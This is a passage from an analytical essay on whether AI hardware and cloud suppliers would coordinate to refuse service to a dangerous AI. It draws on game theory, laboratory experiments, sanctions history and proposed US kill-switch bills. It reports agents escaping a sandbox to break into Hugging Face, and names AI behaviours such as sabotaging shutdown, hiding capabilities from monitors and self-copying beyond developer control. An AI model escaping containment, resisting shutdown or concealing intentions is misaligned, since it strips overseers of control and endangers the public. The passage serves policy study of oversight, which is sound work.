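The two-supplier example leaves out the choice Garman describes, which is to serve the AI under tight controls. Suppose both suppliers have controls that remove nine-tenths of the danger. A supplier that serves alone then expects 30 − 50*p* instead of 30 − 500*p*. The suppliers are in deadlock up to a suspicion of 20% and in a prisoner's dilemma from 20% to 60%, so they would keep serving the AI at almost any plausible level of suspicion. If the controls work, this is the right choice, because the AI's users keep a useful service and the danger is small. If the suppliers are wrong about the controls, they will go on serving an AI that both should have refused.

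The break-in at Hugging Face offers evidence on both sides. OpenAI had tested and approved the isolated environment that its agents escaped from, and they got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It calculated that the monitoring it had since deployed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not applied its best safeguards to those tests. That supports Garman's emphasis on engineering, though an AI that was hiding its intentions might behave well under safeguards it knew about. AWS also sells the kind of controls Garman recommends, which is a reason to treat his confidence with some care.

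### The kill switch bills

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. According to the announcement (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

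Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after certain incidents. These include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, as well as unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first tell a company to restrict access or cut the AI's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect the results.

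Such a law would remove some of the obstacles to refusal. It would specify in advance which warning signs justify action, so companies with different levels of suspicion would not have to agree. At least in the US, they would also not have to worry that their rivals might fail to act. Several of the signs would appear before any catastrophe.

But the bill would apply only to companies that offer an AI to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Going by Anadolu's description, it might not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents played a smaller part.

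Other bills would assign the decision differently. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes Senator John Kennedy's proposal to require a switch but let the companies decide when to use it. This would have made little difference in either of the main cases of 2026, because OpenAI stopped its agents without such a law and Anthropic did not think Fable should be stopped. The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would penalise companies that disobeyed. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency work out how organisations can track AI agents and verify who built them. That could help a firm in Modal's position, which cannot refuse an agent it doesn't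 know it is serving.

Congress has been slow to act on any of them. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to speed up his bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected that it might affect everything from search engines to software for prescribing drugs. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's three AI bills had a timetable for a vote. The House was about to leave for a break until after the November elections. In the autumn, IT Brew still described the AI Kill Switch Act as a proposal and quoted a security executive who thought a universal switch was close to impossible because people use so many different models and agents.

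If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, its emergency orders would go to the company operating the AI. As Anadolu describes it, the bill would require nothing of the chipmakers, cloud firms and power companies that supply that company. If an AI had copied itself to machines its developer did not control, each of those suppliers would still have to decide for itself whether to refuse service.

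## Whether suppliers who want to refuse together would manage it

If the optimists are right that the suppliers are in an assurance game, all of them want to refuse together. They may still fail to do so, because each has to guess what the others will do.

### When refusing is the better bet

In the two-supplier example, a supplier that refuses while the other serves gives up 10. If the other refuses too, refusing beats serving alone by 500*p* − 30, where *p* is the supplier's suspicion. Refusing is therefore worthwhile when the other's chance of refusing is above 10/(500*p* − 20).

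| Suspicion | Loss from refusing if the other serves | Gain from refusing if the other refuses | How likely the other's refusal must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 8% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 20% | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 470 | 2% |

Refusal is risk-dominant above 8%, where a supplier needs less than an even chance that the other will refuse. Between 6% and 8%, the suppliers are in an assurance game and both would prefer joint refusal, but a supplier with no idea what the other will do should serve. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the risk-dominant choice as roughly the best reply to a uniform belief, which for two players means treating the other's choice as a coin toss.

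Real suppliers usually know more about each other than that, but risk dominance arguably matters even when they know each other's payoffs almost exactly.

### Slightly different readings of the same evidence

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied players who each observe the payoffs with a small private error. For suppliers, this could mean that the evidence about the AI supports some particular level of suspicion, and each supplier reads it a little too high or too low. A supplier that arrives at 7% knows that the other's figure is close to its own, but not whether it is higher or lower.

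A supplier that reads less than 6% serves whatever the other does. One that reads just over 6% thinks there is almost an even chance that the other reads less than 6% and will serve. Refusing at that level makes sense only if the other is nearly certain to refuse, so this supplier serves too. Both suppliers can work this out, so one with a slightly higher reading has the same reason to serve. The same reasoning applies to each higher reading up to 8%, where an even chance that the other will refuse is enough to justify refusing. Two suppliers that read 7% will therefore both serve, although each is fairly sure that the other would also prefer joint refusal.

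The argument can also run downwards. If refusing were the better choice at some high level of suspicion whatever the other supplier did, a supplier just below that level would expect the other to be above it about half the time, and would refuse. Refusal would then spread down to 8%. Van Damme and Carlsson showed that in games with two players and two choices, this reasoning leaves only the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero. Every pair of suppliers above 8% would then refuse, which would strongly support the optimists' view.

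But the two-supplier example has no such level, because a supplier always does better to serve if the other serves. There is therefore no level from which refusal could spread to others. Small errors in reading the evidence rule out refusal between 6% and 8% but don't guarantee it at any level.

A modest private loss is enough to change this. Suppose a court would make any supplier that served a dangerous AI pay a further 20. At a suspicion of 10%, this costs a supplier only 2 on average, and serving is still better than refusing by 8 if the other supplier serves. Above 50%, however, a supplier does better to refuse whatever the other does, and refusal then spreads from there down to a suspicion of 7.4%. A law that banned serving an AI only once it was more likely than not to be dangerous would have a similar effect, so in theory it could lead suppliers to refuse at 10% even though none would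 expect a penalty at that level.

This is difficult in practice. Each supplier has to trust the others to follow a long chain of reasoning, and to regard a suspicion above 50% as a real possibility. A supplier that thinks the evidence could never get that strong has no reason to start.

The result is also less tidy with more suppliers. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended it to any number of players and choices, but found that which outcome survives may depend on the exact form of the errors. A simple calculation shows how having more suppliers could make refusal less likely. Take the earlier case in which one supplier is enough to keep the AI running and each gains 10 by serving. Suppose a supplier considers every possible number of refusals among the others equally likely. With two suppliers, refusing is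 the better bet above a suspicion of 4%, and with ten, above 20%. With fifty, refusing is not the better bet even at a suspicion of 100%.

Experiments partly support the theory. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* claims in a footnote that experiments strongly support this way of predicting which equilibrium people choose. But *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* found that uncertainty about the number of players influenced people more than private uncertainty about the payoffs, and that behaviour fit the theory less well when the uncertainty was about payoffs. Suppliers may therefore worry more about how many other hosts the AI could find than about whether a competitor reads the evidence as they do.

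### Groups of fifteen and groups of two

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of game. Each player in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus $0.10 times the player's own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 earned $0.10 if even one other person chose 1.

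No player gains by choosing a lower number than the rest of the group, so no one is tempted to cheat. Cooperation still collapsed in all seven groups. About a third of the players chose 7 in the first round. The players learned their group's lowest number after each round, and by the fourth round it was 1 in every group. By the tenth, 72% of players were choosing 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

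Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. The effect of group size is unsurprising. If each of the other players picks either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is the better bet in a pair when the partner is more than 50% likely to pick 7, but in a group of fifteen, each of the other fourteen has to be more than 95% likely to pick it.

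Joint refusal resembles this game when one willing supplier can undo everyone else's effort. The experiment therefore suggests that suppliers would do better to refuse an input that very few firms can provide, such as high-bandwidth memory, than to organise a refusal by every cloud provider. The laboratory stakes were small, however, and the players were anonymous to each other, while the suppliers of advanced chips and memory have dealt with one another for years. Some economists also think coordination failure is the exception, both in experiments and outside them.

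Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which choosing a high number cost the player nothing, and almost everyone chose 7. When the cost came back, the groups went back to choosing low numbers. If suppliers behave similarly, compensating them for the business they refuse could produce a joint refusal, but it might end when the payments stop.

### Promises that a supplier would make in any case

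Suppliers could talk to each other. Russell Cooper and three colleagues tested how much talking helps in an experiment published in 1992. Each player chose between a certain 800 points and an option that was worth 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. Without communication, nearly all pairs took the safe 800. When one player could first announce a non-binding intention, about half of the pairs reached the better outcome, and when both could, about nine in ten did.

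The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise is informative only if someone who did not mean it would have no reason to make it. In the two-supplier example at 10% suspicion, a supplier that plans to serve expects −20 if the other refuses and −40 if the other serves. It would therefore promise to refuse if that would persuade the other to refuse. In Cooper's experiment, a player who planned to take the safe option got 800 whatever the other player did and had nothing to gain from lying, so the success of talk in that experiment may not carry over to the suppliers.

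In 2000, Gary Charness tested games with payoffs like Aumann's and found that messages still helped, especially when players sent them before choosing what to do. People seem to be more honest, or more trusting, than the theory assumes. It is unclear whether companies would be. Most players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments broke their pledges once the threshold was uncertain enough.

Suppliers could remove the doubt if each backed its promise with a deposit of 11 that it would lose by serving, which would have the same effect as the earlier fine of 11. But competitors that agree to boycott a customer may break competition law, so suppliers might need a government's permission even to discuss refusing.

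### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more recent experiment. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival AI companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. If both chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

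Choosing Unsafe also moved a company 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, and the company with the most steps at the end won 100. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

A single round of this game is a deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. How to classify the whole race depends on the maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe for nine rounds expect 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe expects about 99, so the race looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players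 who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 each, and the whole race is a deadlock.

Players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The planned comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed a negligible difference. A separate measure of each player's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The rival's previous choice did predict a player's next one. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. The effect in the title is weaker. Being ahead went with less Unsafe play only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed.

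The experiment cannot show whether frightened suppliers would refuse together, because its players were never in an assurance game. They had no common disaster to avoid, since the risk fell only on the player who took it. The experiment is more informative about private losses, such as fines. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% reduced Unsafe play by 8 percentage points, and raising it further had no additional effect, which suggests that people respond more to whether a serious penalty exists than to its size. Even this is tentative, since Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries.

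The tendency to copy rivals may weaken the case for openness. The players could see everything their rivals had done, and unsafe choices spread as a result. If suppliers could see each other's accounts with a suspect AI while all of them were still serving it, each might take that as a reason to continue.

### When firms would slow down without being told to

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

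A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as damaging as it is in the model. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example, in which α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half.

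| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace themselves |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Both pace themselves |

The limits differ because of rivalry. When two firms slow down together, each loses some growth but avoids some of the harm that the other's growth would do it, whereas a firm that slows down alone avoids none of that harm. If β were 1.5, the region with two stable outcomes would run from 0.25 to 1. Stronger rivalry therefore reduces the loss from slowing down together but not the loss from slowing down alone, so the outcome depends on trust in more cases.

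In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead that lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing ends about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Two tied firms that pace do 16% better than two that race. In this example, a firm loses fairly little by testing its rival's intentions, though it gives up its lead.

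The middle region is the assurance game again. The region where only pacing is stable exists because the leading firm alone determines the danger, so it can secure a safe period by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. Suppliers that can replace one another never reach the pacing-only region, just as they never reach safe harmony in the four-worlds model, though a sole chipmaker might. Firms that pace themselves also keep selling what they have already built, whereas suppliers that refuse an AI lose its business.

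Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. A firm can cheat during this lag and keep the lead it builds up. Joint pacing fails in the lowest region however short the lag, survives in the middle region only if the lag is short enough, and survives any lag in the highest region. Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With the example's profit rates and a constant hazard, the longest lag they can tolerate is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

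The proposed remedy is for firms to commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps to outside evaluators who work inside the company. For suppliers, the equivalent would be auditors who could quickly report that a data centre had started running the AI again. But joint racing remains an equilibrium in the model whatever the lag, so openness can help sustain a joint slowdown, though it does not by itself bring one about.

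### Coalitions that agree and then fall apart

Governments have long refused to trade with certain targets and tried to get others to join them. Whether these coalitions last is a rough test of which game their members are in. If a coalition agrees on a refusal and then erodes, its members were probably in something like a prisoner's dilemma, whereas if it holds without punishments, they were more likely in an assurance game.

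Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tried to explain why economic sanctions had not worked better when more countries joined in. Several studies had found that they worked worse. Using a distinction from Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, he asked whether the trouble lay in bargaining over the terms or in enforcing them afterwards. His data covered sanctions between 1914 and 1990. In 61 of the 110 episodes he compared, no other country cooperated with the one leading the sanctions, and only ten had significant cooperation.

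Broader cooperation was associated with larger concessions from the target when an international organisation supported it, and with smaller concessions when none did. Drezner found little sign that broad coalitions failed because they took on the hardest disputes or made demands that left no room for compromise. He concluded that coalitions without this support tend to break up, and that targets know this and wait for it to happen.

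Smuggling was also common. More than a thousand loaded trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week during the United Nations sanctions on Yugoslavia. But sanctions still cost the target more when more countries took part, so Drezner thinks governments that openly withdrew did more to undermine sanctions than secret trade did.

His main example is the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other main grain exporters met and promised to limit their own sales. A few days later, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina left the agreement. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

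This coalition eroded, but its members do not all seem to have had the same payoffs. Argentina left for a better price while the others were still holding back, as a supplier in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock would. Australia and Canada left only after Argentina had, which is also how suppliers in an assurance game would behave. One member with different payoffs may therefore be enough to break up a coalition that the rest would have kept, so the erosion alone is not evidence that every member wanted to leave.

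The developer of a suspect AI could make the same kind of offer. In the two-supplier example, adding 25% to what a supplier earns by serving alone raises the lowest suspicion at which the game is an assurance game from 6% to 7.5%. At a suspicion of 8%, each supplier must then be 80% sure that the other will refuse before it is worth refusing too, up from 50%.

Drezner argues that international organisations hold coalitions together mostly by reassuring members in advance, not by punishing those who leave. That would support the optimists, because reassurance is of little use in a prisoner's dilemma. But the organisations in his account also changed the payoffs by channelling payments to wavering states, such as Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and by making it more embarrassing to leave. International organisations supported only 24 of the episodes, perhaps because they preferred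 causes to which governments were already committed. The data measure what the target conceded, not how long each member held out, so the erosion is partly an inference.

Suppliers also have a stronger motive to refuse a dangerous AI than countries have to join sanctions. A country that joined the grain embargo lost little if the embargo failed, whereas a supplier that refused to serve an AI it feared would be trying to save itself. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI don't show whether suppliers would refuse together, because one company was controlling its own models.

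### Fines, guarantees and payments

Each of these results suggests a way to help suppliers refuse, but which one works depends on the game they are in. In the two-supplier example, three measures of the same size have quite different effects.

| Measure | At 4% suspicion (prisoner's dilemma) | At 10% suspicion (assurance game) |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of 11 for serving | Both refuse, and nobody pays | Both refuse, and nobody pays |
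| A guarantee of 11 to a supplier that refuses while the other serves | One refuses and collects 11, and the other serves | Both refuse, and the guarantor pays nothing |
| A payment of 11 to every supplier that refuses | Both refuse, at a cost of 22 | Both refuse, at a cost of 22 |

A fine is the cheapest measure that works in both games, provided that an authority can impose it on every supplier that matters. If nobody can fine a state, the others may have to pay it to join the refusal, as members of the coalition against Iraq paid others to join. The payment would have to be far higher than 11 if the state expected the AI to rescue it from a rival.

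The guarantee fits the optimists' case best. Suppliers in an assurance game keep serving only because they fear refusing alone, and the guarantee insures them against that. At 10% suspicion, a supplier with a guarantee of 11 gets −39 by refusing alone and −40 by serving alongside the other, so it refuses whatever it expects the other to do. Both then refuse, and neither claims on the guarantee. Governments or a group of insurers could offer such a guarantee across borders, where no one can impose fines. It would have to stay in place, though. The players in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment went back to low numbers as soon as a high number could cost them money again.

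The guarantee fails in a prisoner's dilemma because a supplier at 4% suspicion gains most by serving while the other refuses. If one supplier takes the guarantee, the other earns 10 by serving alone and nothing by joining the refusal. The same happens if only one of the two is below 6%. The AI keeps running, and the guarantor still pays the more cautious supplier for refusing.

Publishing reports on who is still serving the AI would cost less than any of these. The reports would help most after the suppliers had begun to refuse, when one of them might quietly resume. Before that, they would mostly show everyone serving. It may be better to start with a few suppliers of one scarce input, covered by a guarantee or a fine, and to publish their refusal only once it is in place.

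A guarantor can also learn from the claims it receives. A claim means that some supplier kept serving although the others had stopped. That supplier may have expected the others to keep serving too, in which case proof of their refusal could change its mind. If it served knowing they had stopped, more reassurance will not help, and only a penalty or a better offer might.
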